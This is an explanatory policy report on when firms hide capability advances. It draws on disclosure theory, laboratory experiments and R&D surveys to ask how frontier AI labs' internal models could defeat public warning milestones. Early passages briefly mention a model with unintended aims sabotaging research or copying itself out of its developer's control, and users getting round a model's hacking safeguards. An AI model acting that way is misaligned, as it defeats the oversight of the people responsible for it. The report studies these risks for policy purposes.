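# When firms conceal capability advances, and what that means for AI warning signs

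## What it means to conceal an advance, and how that could defeat a warning

Companies usually know more about their own technology than outsiders do. When a firm finds a way to make a product do something new, or finds that the product causes harm, its managers decide whether to tell outsiders, when, and how much. Economists, historians and medical researchers have studied these decisions for decades. The subject now matters in artificial intelligence too, because developers use their strongest models internally before the public hears of them.

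Many plans for advanced AI are promises to act later. For example, a government will bring in stricter rules, or a company will tighten its security, once a model can do some stated thing, such as run a research project unaided. These plans often depend on a public milestone, an event that outsiders can see and treat as a sign of progress, such as a benchmark score, a product release or a mathematical proof. If a company reaches the stated capability in private, outsiders will see no milestone and will not know that it is time to act.

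That matters because AI models can be dangerous before customers get hold of them, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues. (METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models.) Thieves could steal a finished model from its developer's computers, or an employee could misuse it. A model that had picked up aims nobody intended could sabotage later research or copy itself out of the company's control. All of these could happen before release, and some could happen during training.

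The firms in this report are frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company while the public cannot use it, which is roughly the definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Staff use such models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any model doing sensitive work inside a lab, even if customers can buy it too. That definition suits a study of accidents, but the narrower one works better for a study of concealment because it depends on whether outsiders can access the model.

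### What a firm can hide, and how

Concealment means keeping outsiders from learning of an advance or a danger. A firm can hide that an advance exists, how its engineers achieved it, how large it is, or what harm it could do. It can easily hide one of these while disclosing another. For example, it may publicize a new capability but keep the method secret for years.

The law gives inventors two main ways to protect a method, patents and trade secrets. A patent grants exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years, and in exchange the inventor must publish how it works. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep private. It never expires, but it gives no protection against a rival who works out the same thing independently.

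The simplest way for a company to conceal an advance is to say nothing about it. *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, uses the term "undisclosed models" for AI systems that only a company's staff know about. Its most extreme example is Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, who also co-founded OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence has never released a model, and according to the paper, the US government has no visibility into the company at all.

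A firm that delays disclosure stays silent about an advance for a time, then reveals it. An employee does the same when she accepts a job elsewhere in March but doesn't tell her manager until April, after her bonus has come through. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The time between an advance existing inside a firm and outsiders learning of it is a disclosure lag.

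In selective reporting, a firm says only true things but misleads people by leaving others out. For example, a lab could publish an internal model's mathematics scores but withhold its hacking scores.

Understatement means presenting an advance as smaller than it is, as when a strong chess player tells a stranger only that he knows the rules. The closest AI case is mild. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that sentence with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, the company's central estimate was also just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public sentence matched the company's best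 guess but left out how close the call was.

A firm redacts a document when it removes passages before handing over the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended heavily on that material.

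Open redaction deprives outsiders of evidence, while selective reporting and understatement can also leave them with a false picture. A home buyer who sees that the page about the roof is blacked out knows to ask about the roof. Parents who see only their child's good marks have no such prompt, and they end up more confident than they should be.

A firm can conceal an advance without acting in bad faith. METR, which wants more openness from the labs, accepts that responsible disclosure need not be immediate. It compares this to software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw does not publish it the same day. It also grants that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft.

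### Disclosure without release

Disclosing an advance means telling outsiders that it exists or what it can do, while releasing it means letting them use it. People tend to conflate the two in public discussion, perhaps because companies do both on the same day for most products.

AI labs often disclose a model before outsiders can use it. OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, in December 2024 and released it four months later. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that OpenAI would not release another model, which had reached gold-medal standard on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, for months more. A year later, Anthropic revealed in a published risk report that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. An unreleased research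 version of Claude also produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, so outsiders could read the proof but could not use the model.

Holding back a release is therefore not concealment in itself, and for a dangerous model it may be the careful choice. But it can mislead outsiders who judge progress by releases, because a release shows only the minimum a lab can do. By November 2026 the gap between released and unreleased models was large, as Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described how such a gap could become routine if a company trains a large model, never sells it, and uses it to produce cheaper, weaker models for customers.

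A firm can also disclose an advance to some people and conceal it from others. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs give the public high-level summaries of their internal models, withhold some details for a short time, and share the most sensitive material only with regulators or with auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. A warning could work under this arrangement even if only a few officials knew of the advance, provided they had the power to act.

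### Good news and bad news

A firm that makes a capability advance ordinarily has a reason to announce it, because investors and customers would welcome the news, and a reason to conceal it, because rivals would hear too. When a firm has evidence that its product does harm, it fears customers, courts and regulators more than competitors. Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for what a firm loses when disclosed information helps its rivals or provokes its regulators.

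Researchers have mostly studied hidden good news and hidden bad news separately. Those who study good news use patents and surveys of managers to examine appropriability, which is the extent to which a firm can keep the profits from its own invention. Research on bad news covers how people interpret silence and what happens to unwelcome results, such as failed clinical trials that drug companies leave unpublished.

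A finding that an AI model is dangerously capable is both commercially sensitive information and evidence of a hazard. Suppose a lab discovers that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. The discovery would show investors that the lab is ahead, competitors that the capability is achievable, and regulators that the model is a hazard. Charnock and colleagues include both commercial and regulatory concerns among a lab's reasons for staying quiet. Details about an internal model could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, and admitting that models work with little human oversight could attract regulators' scrutiny.

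The second worry has some basis. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version less capable at hacking and in some other fields. Officials had reportedly learned that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking skills. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, and the department lifted its controls on Fable at the end of the month. As the America First Policy Institute pointed out, the order named only those two models, so foreign staff could in principle have kept using a stronger model that the government had not heard of. A lab could conclude that keeping a new model secret would help it avoid such restrictions.

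But a lab can also have reason to advertise a danger. Anthropic published detailed test results for its first Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it. Theories that consider only good news or only bad news would therefore not settle whether a lab will disclose or conceal an advance.

### The five links of a warning

For a public milestone to work as an alarm, five things have to happen in order:

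1. The advance occurs.
2. The firm notices it.
3. Outsiders learn of it.
4. They believe it.
5. Enough time remains to act.

Concealment cannot affect the first link. The second can fail even when a company hides nothing, because it is hard to measure what a model can do. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks were not difficult enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Stix and colleagues add that developers may find out what an internal model can do only by using it, sometimes after something has gone wrong.

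Even with good measurements, a firm and an outside reviewer may disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI-driven research in advance, and says it will take further precautions when that threshold is reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Such a disagreement can arise without concealment. But a firm that would rather not know whether its model has crossed a line can decline to test, leaving it with no result to disclose.

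A company that says nothing about an advance breaks the third link completely. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this is so easy in AI. Once a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. None of this happens while a model is kept inside the company, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug development, where companies must send trial protocols and results to the regulator before they can sell a drug.

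AI testing has tended to follow releases. A presidential order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of powerful models for up to 30 days before a developer shares them with trusted partners, so it leaves out models that the developer intends to keep internal. The order also mentions models under development, but the America First Policy Institute found it unclear whether that wording involves any testing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed companies' internal AI agents as of a given period and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, regardless of what the companies were releasing.

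Redaction mainly weakens the fourth link, belief, because outsiders hear the conclusion but cannot check it. METR said that the cuts to its Anthropic assessment left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Leaks are also hard to check. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for her account of internal models too powerful to release safely, but readers cannot test the models. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned a culture of boasting as one of the things that bring capabilities into the open. It probably does, but people who have heard many boasts may not believe a true one.

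Delay can defeat a warning at the fifth link by leaving too little time to prepare. A warning is useful only if *L* + *P* is no greater than *T*, where *L* is the disclosure lag, *P* is the time society needs to prepare, and *T* is the time between when an advance exists and when it can do serious harm. Suppose other developers, including careless ones, will reach a capability nine months after the first lab does, and a defence takes six months to build. The first lab could then wait at most three months before disclosing the capability. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The same lag here would leave only three months to build the defence, half the time needed.

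By the same arithmetic, disclosure matters even when release would be a mistake. AI Frontiers calls the time between a capability's appearance inside a lab and its public release an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms, for example, could use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything comparable. A lab that discloses early and releases late lengthens this buffer. If the lab stays silent and releases late, the buffer is just as long, but almost nobody is using it. And where an internal model speeds up work on its own successor, *T* for the next advance may shrink while *L* stays the same.

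### What different kinds of evidence can show

Each source of evidence on how often any of this happens covers only part of the question. Economists' models show when a firm gains by staying silent. In one of them, the unravelling argument, listeners treat silence as bad news, so nearly every firm ends up disclosing. Laboratory experiments can test this directly, because the experimenter knows what the silent party knew. Surveys of R&D managers cover thousands of inventions too ordinary for historians to write about, but they rely on the managers to report accurately. Patent records are dated, so they can be used to measure some lags, but they leave out inventions kept as trade secrets. Past cases show how secrets came out, but they are a skewed sample because nobody can study a secret that never did. The best counts of hidden bad news come from clinical trials, because a register can list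 a study before anyone knows its result.

Evidence about the AI labs themselves is more direct but much thinner. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views* who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. These are forecasts from a small group of well-placed people, not observations of what labs have done. Stix and colleagues found only a handful of public examples of models that had stayed inside a company for a long time, and they attributed this to how little companies publish about the practice.

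## Theory and laboratory experiments on when silence pays

Firms often stay silent, even though the unravelling argument implies that concealment should be almost impossible. The argument assumes, among other things, that a firm can prove what it knows and that everyone knows the firm has that information. Later theorists looked for the assumption that fails. Which one fails matters because some failures lead firms to hide only poor results, while others lead them to hide their best ones.

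### Why silence should give a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explained the idea with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the buyer cannot see inside. The seller may not print a false label, but he may leave the label blank or print something vague, such as "at least six apples". A buyer who reads that should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who sees a blank label should expect an empty box.

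Suppose many firms sell products whose quality runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each firm knows its own quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect, and every firm wants the highest price it can get.

If all the firms kept quiet, buyers would expect the average quality and pay $50. A firm with a quality of 70 would lose $20 that way, so it discloses, and so does every other firm above 50. The firms that are still silent now average 25, and buyers cut their price to match. That gives the better ones among them a reason to speak up too:

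| Quality of firms still silent | What buyers pay a silent firm | Firms that now disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | $50 | above 50 |
| 0 to 50 | $25 | 25 to 50 |
| 0 to 25 | $12.50 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 0 to 12.5 | $6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 |

The process continues until it reaches a quality of zero, where a firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. If every firm below some level *t* stays silent, buyers pay a silent firm *t*/2, and a firm just below *t* can get almost twice as much by disclosing.

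Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of the result for a salesman and a buyer who decides how much to buy. The buyer, with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assumes that the salesman leaves something out only if it is very unfavourable, so he does best to tell her everything. The result does not depend on competition between sellers. Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, and Grossman chose him because he has the strongest reason to mislead.

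Where unravelling works, a law against lying is enough, and laws that force firms to disclose are unnecessary. But unravelling requires claims that outsiders can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is much harder to check. Grossman showed that a guarantee can sometimes stand in for proof. A car maker may be unable to prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of a maker that offers less than a full warranty.

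Milgrom's buyer must also be able to check the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. Milgrom recognized that this assumption was extreme, and he also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. If the salesman has ten facts and she has time for three, he gives her the best three. She is not fooled, because she assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. But she needs to know that there were ten. A reader who sees three good benchmark scores from an AI lab usually does not know how many tests the lab ran.

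### Costly disclosure and firms with nothing to report

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a model in which disclosure costs the firm money. The cost might be an audit fee or a proprietary cost, such as profit lost to a rival.

Suppose that disclosing costs every firm $10. A firm with a quality of *t* then keeps *t* − 10 if it discloses. If all the firms below *t* are silent, it gets *t*/2 by joining them. These amounts are equal at *t* = 20, so firms above 20 disclose and firms below 20 stay silent. The silent firms have an average quality of 10, so buyers pay them $10. A firm with a quality of 30 does better by disclosing, which leaves it with $20, but a firm with a quality of 15 would keep only $5.

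The cut-off in this example is twice the cost, so no firm would disclose at a cost of $50. The cost may fall over time, for instance as rivals catch up and have less to learn. Zhu points out in lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper that the cut-off would then fall too, which might explain why companies report some results late. If the cost starts at $30, a firm with a quality of 90 discloses immediately. A firm with a quality of 40 waits until the cost drops below $20, without deceiving anyone.

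In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers also withhold news that rivals could not use, such as a forecast of the year's earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any news. If only half of firms know their own quality and the rest cannot prove that they don't, a firm that knows its quality is poor can stay silent and pass for one that has nothing to report.

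To find the cut-off, take 100 firms. Fifty know nothing, and their average quality is 50. Of the fifty that are informed, *t*/2 fall below the cut-off, and their average quality is also *t*/2. The average quality of all the silent firms is therefore

(50 × 50 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) ÷ (50 + *t*/2).

A firm at the cut-off gets the same price whether it discloses or stays silent, so this average must equal *t*. The equation simplifies to *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, which has a positive solution of about 41.4. Informed firms with a quality below that stay silent, and buyers pay about $41 for a silent firm's product. Roughly 71 of the 100 firms say nothing, and 21 of those know their quality and are withholding it. A silent firm with a quality of 10 sells its product for about four times what it is worth.

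This model fits hidden bad news well. A company whose own study has found that its product is harmful can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran a study. This is harder when outsiders know that most firms have run one. If nine firms in ten are informed, the cut-off falls from 41 to 24, and if 99 in 100 are, it falls to 9. A legal duty to run a test could therefore lead firms to disclose bad results even if the law did not require them to publish, provided that everyone knew about the duty and firms could prove what they had found.

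In both of these models, the firms with the best news still disclose it. This result depends on disclosure costing the same for good and very good news. If that condition held, it would reassure anyone who relies on public milestones, since a large capability advance is usually excellent news for the company that makes it.

### How the best news can stay hidden

Rivals have more reason to copy a major advance than a minor one, and regulators have more reason to step in. Suppose disclosure is free for firms with a quality of up to 80, but a firm that discloses a higher quality loses $60 because rivals imitate it or regulators restrict it. These figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured their equivalents for a real industry.

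The example also depends on three assumptions. First, a firm either proves its exact quality or says nothing, so an excellent firm cannot protect itself by proving only that it is "at least 79". Second, rivals and regulators act only on what a firm discloses, and they leave silent firms alone. Third, buyers understand all this but cannot tell silent firms apart.

If every firm again starts out silent, buyers pay $50. Firms with a quality between 50 and 80 disclose, as before. A firm with a quality of 100 would keep only $40 after the loss from disclosing, so it stays silent, as does every other firm above 80. The silent firms now include both the bottom half and the top fifth, and their average quality is about 43.6. Buyers cut their price to that level, so firms between about 44 and 50 disclose as well.

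The process soon settles. For every 100 firms there are *t* silent firms at the bottom with an average quality of *t*/2, and 20 silent firms at the top with an average quality of 90. Buyers pay the average of the two groups, and that price must equal *t*:

(*t* × *t*/2 + 20 × 90) ÷ (*t* + 20) = *t*.

This simplifies to *t*² + 40*t* = 3,600, so *t* is about 43.2. Firms below about 43 or above 80 stay silent, and those in between disclose.

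No firm can do better by switching. The best firm gets $43 by staying silent and would get $40 by disclosing. A firm with a quality of 60 gets $60 by disclosing and would get $43 by staying silent. About 63 firms in 100 stay silent, and nearly a third of those are the 20 best firms. Buyers pay the right price on average, but they are wrong about almost every silent firm. An outsider who followed the unravelling argument and took silence as a sign of failure would be most wrong about the 20 best.

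The same numbers also allow full disclosure. If buyers assumed that any silent firm had a quality of zero, the best firm would disclose and keep $40 rather than get nothing, and a firm with a quality of 81 would disclose and keep $21. Since every firm would disclose, buyers would never learn that this assumption was too harsh. A loss of $60 therefore makes it possible for the top firms to hide, but whether they do depends on what buyers already believe about silence.

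The size of the loss matters a great deal within a narrow range. If it were $55, the best firm would disclose because it would keep $45 by doing so. Buyers would then think less of the firms still silent, and the next-best firms would follow until every firm disclosed. If the loss were $100 or more, no firm above 80 could gain by disclosing, so full disclosure would be impossible. The cut-off at the bottom would still be 43.

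In Alfred Wagenhofer's fuller model, published in 1990, an opponent such as a competitor sees what the firm discloses and decides whether to act against it. In the simpler example, silence protects the firm only because the example assumes nobody acts against silent firms. If a regulator inspected every silent firm, or rivals raced to match whatever they suspected those firms had, the top firms would suffer much of the loss anyway and have less reason to keep quiet.

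### What inventors reveal, and to whom

These examples treat quality as a single number that a firm either reveals or conceals. An inventor has more options, because she can show that an invention works without explaining how. She may also have to persuade people who could take the idea from her.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a difficulty in selling ideas, now called Arrow's information paradox. A buyer does not know what the information is worth until she has it, but once she has it she no longer needs to pay. If a chemist with a cheaper way to make a dye keeps the recipe to himself, a manufacturer has little reason to believe him, but if he explains it, the manufacturer can use it for nothing. A patent or a confidentiality agreement would help, and so would demonstrating the method's results with a sample of the dye while keeping the recipe secret.

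Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter studied a related problem in 1983. In their model, a firm racing to complete an invention needs money from investors, who will offer better terms if they know how far it has got. The firm would like to tell investors without telling rivals, but whatever it says to the financial markets also reaches its rivals, who can use the information.

The firm reveals part of what it knows and keeps the rest to use in the race against its rivals. It discloses enough to set itself apart from firms that know less and so cannot match the disclosure. Its rivals learn something, but the firm accepts this because the disclosure lets it raise capital more cheaply. So a firm with plenty of cash, or with investors it can brief in private, has less reason to say anything in public.

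Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, asked how the size of an invention affects what a firm reveals about it. In their model, an innovator has found a cheaper way to make a product, while its only rival still uses the old method. The innovator decides whether to take out a patent and how much of its know-how to disclose. The rival can use whatever it learns, but may have to pay damages if there is a patent. Both firms then decide how much to produce.

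The innovator wants to look as efficient as possible, because a rival that believes it faces a very efficient competitor will produce less. But it can convince the rival only by disclosing know-how, and that lowers the rival's costs too. The innovator resolves this differently depending on the size of the invention:

- If the invention is small, the innovator patents it and discloses everything. The rival does not copy it, because so small a saving is not worth the risk of a lawsuit.
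- If it is of medium size, the innovator patents it but discloses only part of the know-how. The rival copies that part, and the damages it expects to pay work like a licence fee.
- If it is large and patents are weak, the innovator does without a patent and relies mainly on secrecy. It gives up the damages, but it can get away with disclosing less.

In this model, a patent's strength is the share of revenue that the rival can expect to pay in damages. If there is a 50% chance that a court finds infringement, and it would then award a 20% royalty, that share is 10%. Large inventions go unpatented only if the share is below a third and the old method was expensive enough to leave room for a big improvement. For medium-sized inventions, if the share were 20%, the innovator would reveal 40 cents of each additional dollar of cost savings.

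In this model, the innovator conceals how its biggest advances work, but the rival still learns that they exist and how much they are worth. The rival infers the exact size of the invention from what the innovator discloses and from whether the innovator has patented it. A firm with a lesser invention would not gain by giving up its patent, so a firm that does so shows that it has something big.

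Anton and Yao give the Ford Motor Company as a possible example. Between 1913 and 1915, Ford let journalists write at length about its moving assembly line, which it had not patented, and one series of magazine articles became a 440-page book. The company may have wanted competitors to see how low its costs were and conclude that they could not win by competing directly. But the articles did not contain everything another manufacturer would have needed to make the system work.

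The rival in this model does no research of its own. In *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection*, Mosel (2012) has both firms do research and makes patents cost money. If two firms each have a 90% chance of solving the same problem, both will solve it 81% of the time. A firm that kept its solution secret then has no lead to protect, but a patent would still have been worth having. With strong patents, firms in Mosel's model therefore patent their large inventions and keep secret the small ones, which would not repay the fees. With weak patents, they patent medium-sized inventions and keep the smallest and largest secret.

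Mosel compared these predictions with survey answers from firms with fewer than 50 employees in 14 European countries. Firms whose innovations were new to the market, not just to the firm, were more likely to have filed a patent. When he measured an innovation's size by its share of the firm's sales, patenting first rose with size and then fell. He found no support for the rule that firms patent small inventions and hide large ones. However, his data recorded only whether a firm had filed a patent, so he had to assume that inventions without one were secret. The results also may not hold for large companies.

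### Disclosure as a weapon in a race

A firm that is ahead in a race may want its rivals to know it. *Strategic disclosure* is an announcement that a firm makes to change what a competitor does. *Protecting Innovation Through Patents and Trade Secrets* describes a 2008 model by Gill in which the leader reveals its progress to persuade a competitor to drop out.

Suppose a rival would have to spend another $30 million to stay in a race for a prize worth $100 million. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning, it expects to win $50 million on average, so it carries on. If the leader then proves that it has solved the hardest part, the rival may put its chance at 20%. It now expects only $20 million, so it gives up. But the rival may also learn something useful from the proof. If that raises its chance to 35%, it will stay in the race, and the leader will have helped a competitor without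 getting it to quit.

Partial disclosure can also protect a secret. In a 2007 model by Ponce, which the same review describes, an innovator keeps its invention secret but reveals enough to stop a second inventor from patenting it. This can work because patents cover only new inventions, so a published description can block a later claim. The innovator gives up some know-how to keep the right to use its own invention.

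In other models in the review, a firm with a long lead that expects to stay ahead by inventing something new before long prefers secrecy to patents, while firms that are close together tend to patent. These models concern the choice of legal protection, so they do not show directly whether a leader would also hide its lead. A leader has a reason to announce its progress if it thinks its rivals might quit, and a reason to keep quiet if it thinks they would copy it or work harder, but theory alone cannot settle how they would react.

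### Silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory. One participant, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to another participant, the receiver, or stayed silent. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

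According to the theory, only senders with a 1 should stay silent. If receivers responded to silence by guessing 3, the average of all five numbers, senders with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, so receivers should guess 2, and senders with a 3 would show theirs too. That would leave 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so senders with a 2 would do the same.

In the experiment, senders showed their numbers when these were favourable but often withheld them when they were not. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected others to do. Senders' willingness to withhold was closely related to how they thought receivers would respond, and on average they were right. Many receivers did guess too high when a sender showed them nothing, so senders were not staying silent out of confusion.

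Receivers trusted silent senders too much when they were not repeatedly told how their guesses had turned out. Receivers who learn after every round what number a silent sender held can discover that it was usually low. Outside the laboratory, people rarely get such feedback, because they may never find out what a silent company knew.

Even a minority of trusting buyers can make silence profitable for many firms. In the earlier example, where firms' qualities range from 0 to 100, suppose that disclosure is free again. A quarter of buyers always offer a silent firm $50, the rest offer the true average quality of silent firms, and each silent firm receives the average offer. Firms below 20 then stay silent. Their average quality is 10, so the careful buyers offer $10, and the average offer is a quarter of $50 plus three-quarters of $10, which is $20. Having a quarter of buyers be naive therefore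 reduces disclosure as much as a $10 disclosure cost would.

Receivers in this experiment overestimated the numbers that senders withheld. Underestimating would matter more for a hidden capability, because outsiders would think a firm had nothing when it had a great deal. The experiment could not reveal that mistake, because a sender with the highest number, 5, lost nothing by showing it. Testing for it would require a version in which senders were penalized if receivers saw the highest number.

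Students playing for small sums also differ greatly from a company with lawyers, a board and a share price. Professional investors have more practice at interpreting silence and more money at stake, so they may be harder to fool. However, the receivers in the experiment had an easier task than any investor, because they knew that the sender had a number, that it was between 1 and 5, and that the sender could not lie. The experiment shows that people can misread silence even under those conditions, but not how often markets or governments do.

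Theorists also haven't agreed on one account of why firms disclose. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a later survey of the field, Verrecchia was still recommending a starting point for a comprehensive theory. Most of the models here also treat the firm as a single decision-maker, but in a real company a manager may be protecting her bonus and an engineer may talk to a friend at a competitor.

Most importantly, the models assume the costs that determine the outcome. In the example with silence at both ends, a loss of $55 leads to full disclosure, while a loss of $60 lets the top fifth stay silent. No one can work out from theory alone whether a particular firm's loss is above or below that threshold. The firm's managers are better placed to judge what disclosure would cost. In a survey of US firms that Anton and Yao cite, managers rated secrecy above patents for protecting the profits from their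 inventions.

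## What R&D managers say in surveys about secrecy

Since the early 1980s, economists have asked thousands of R&D managers how their firms keep the profits from inventions. Managers in nearly every survey have ranked secrecy ahead of patents for new processes, meaning better ways of making things. Their answers about new products vary more by country, decade and firm size.

### The Yale survey

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the results of what economists call the Yale survey, which collected answers from 650 senior R&D managers in 130 lines of business, from drugs and semiconductors to sawmills. The researchers approached only publicly traded companies, so the survey offers little evidence about start-ups. Each manager described what was typical of the industry. This made managers more willing to answer,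 because they did not have to reveal what their own companies did.

The managers rated several ways of protecting a new product or process, from 1 for "not at all effective" to 7 for "very effective". These were the average ratings:

| Means of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and service efforts | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Lead time (being first) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Cutting costs quickly through experience | 5.1 | 5.0 |
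| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 |

R&D managers ranked secrecy last for protecting products but above patents for protecting processes. Levin and colleagues thought firms had more reason to hide processes and could do so more easily. A company with a better pump wants customers to know about it and has to sell it to them, so a competitor can buy one and take it apart. But the company can keep a better way of casting the pump's housing inside the factory, and it may choose not to patent the method in order to hide how it works, or even that it exists.

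The managers' views on how rivals learn about each other's technology fit this explanation. They rated taking a product apart at 4.8 as a way to learn about new products and 4.1 as a way to learn about new processes. They rated hiring away the inventor's research staff at about 4 for both, so keeping a process inside the factory does little to stop employees from taking the secret with them when they leave.

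Managers also said that patents often disappointed them mainly because competitors could legally "invent around" a patent by finding a version it did not cover. Chemistry was the main exception, because it is fairly easy to show that two molecules are identical. Managers in the drug industry gave product patents 6.5 out of 7.

### The Carnegie Mellon survey

In 1994 Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked similar questions with a more concrete scale. They received answers from 1,478 R&D labs in US manufacturing and, in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), analyzed the 1,165 that remained after they excluded the smallest firms. Each manager estimated the share of the lab's recent innovations for which a given mechanism had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. The shares add up to more than 100% because firms combine mechanisms. A chemical company may patent some elements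 of an invention and keep others secret.

The table gives the average shares for all industries and for four that depend heavily on research. In each cell, the first figure is for products and the second is for processes.

| Industry | Secrecy | Patents | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 51% / 51% | 35% / 23% | 53% / 38% |
| Drugs | 54% / 68% | 50% / 36% | 50% / 36% |
| Semiconductors | 60% / 58% | 27% / 23% | 53% / 48% |
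| Computers | 44% / 43% | 41% / 30% | 61% / 40% |
| Communications equipment | 47% / 35% | 26% / 15% | 66% / 43% |

Across all industries, secrecy was effective for about half of both product and process innovations. It was the most effective protection for processes because patents and lead time were less effective for them than for products.

Drug makers show the difference between products and processes most clearly. They applied for patents on 96% of their product innovations, the highest share of any industry, but on only 42% of their process innovations. A company may disclose a molecule's structure in a patent but keep secret how it makes the molecule cheaply.

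Makers of computers and communications equipment relied more on being first to market with new products than on secrecy. These two industries are among the closest in the survey to today's AI labs, but the figures are rough because only 25 computer labs and 34 communications labs answered the questions about products.

Managers also explained their most recent decision not to patent an invention. About 65% said that rivals could invent around a patent, 55% that it was hard to show the invention was new, and 47% that the application would disclose too much. When asked to choose one main reason, 24% chose disclosure. One chemical executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" Disclosure probably worries firms most when a patent is also easy to invent around, because the published description then gives rivals a head start on an alternative.

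Secrecy seemed to have become much more important since the Yale survey. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. In the Yale survey, secrecy was not among the top two mechanisms for protecting products in any of these industries, but by 1994 it ranked in the top two in 24 of them. For processes, the number of industries rose from 12 to 31.

Cohen and colleagues did not know what had caused the rise. Some of it could be due to the surveys' different scales and partly different lists of mechanisms. But in a 1995 National Science Foundation pilot survey of 236 firms, which used a scale much like Yale's, secrecy also came just behind lead time and far ahead of patents for products. The rise was therefore probably real, though its size is unknown.

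### Surveys in Europe and Japan, and newer US data

*The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2014) reviews the surveys that followed. In the largest European one, Anthony Arundel (2001) studied up to 2,849 R&D-performing manufacturing firms in seven countries. For products, 54% of firms valued lead time most, 17% secrecy and 11% patents. For processes, the figures were 47%, 20% and 7%. Smaller firms valued secrecy more than larger ones did.

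In a separate survey of the European Union's largest industrial firms, patents ranked above secrecy for products, with 67% of firms considering patents highly important and 54% saying the same of secrecy. For processes, secrecy ranked above patents as usual, at 65% to 46%.

Japanese managers answered the Carnegie Mellon questions at about the same time as the Americans. They found secrecy effective for only 26% of product innovations, about half the US figure. The gap makes it less likely that the wording of the questions pushed American managers towards rating secrecy highly, and it suggests that secrecy's effectiveness depends on the law as well as the technology. Japan gave a patent to whoever filed first, while the United States then gave it to whoever invented first, so a Japanese company that kept quiet ran a greater risk of losing the patent to a rival. Even in Japan, managers found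 secrecy effective for 29% of process innovations and patents for 25%.

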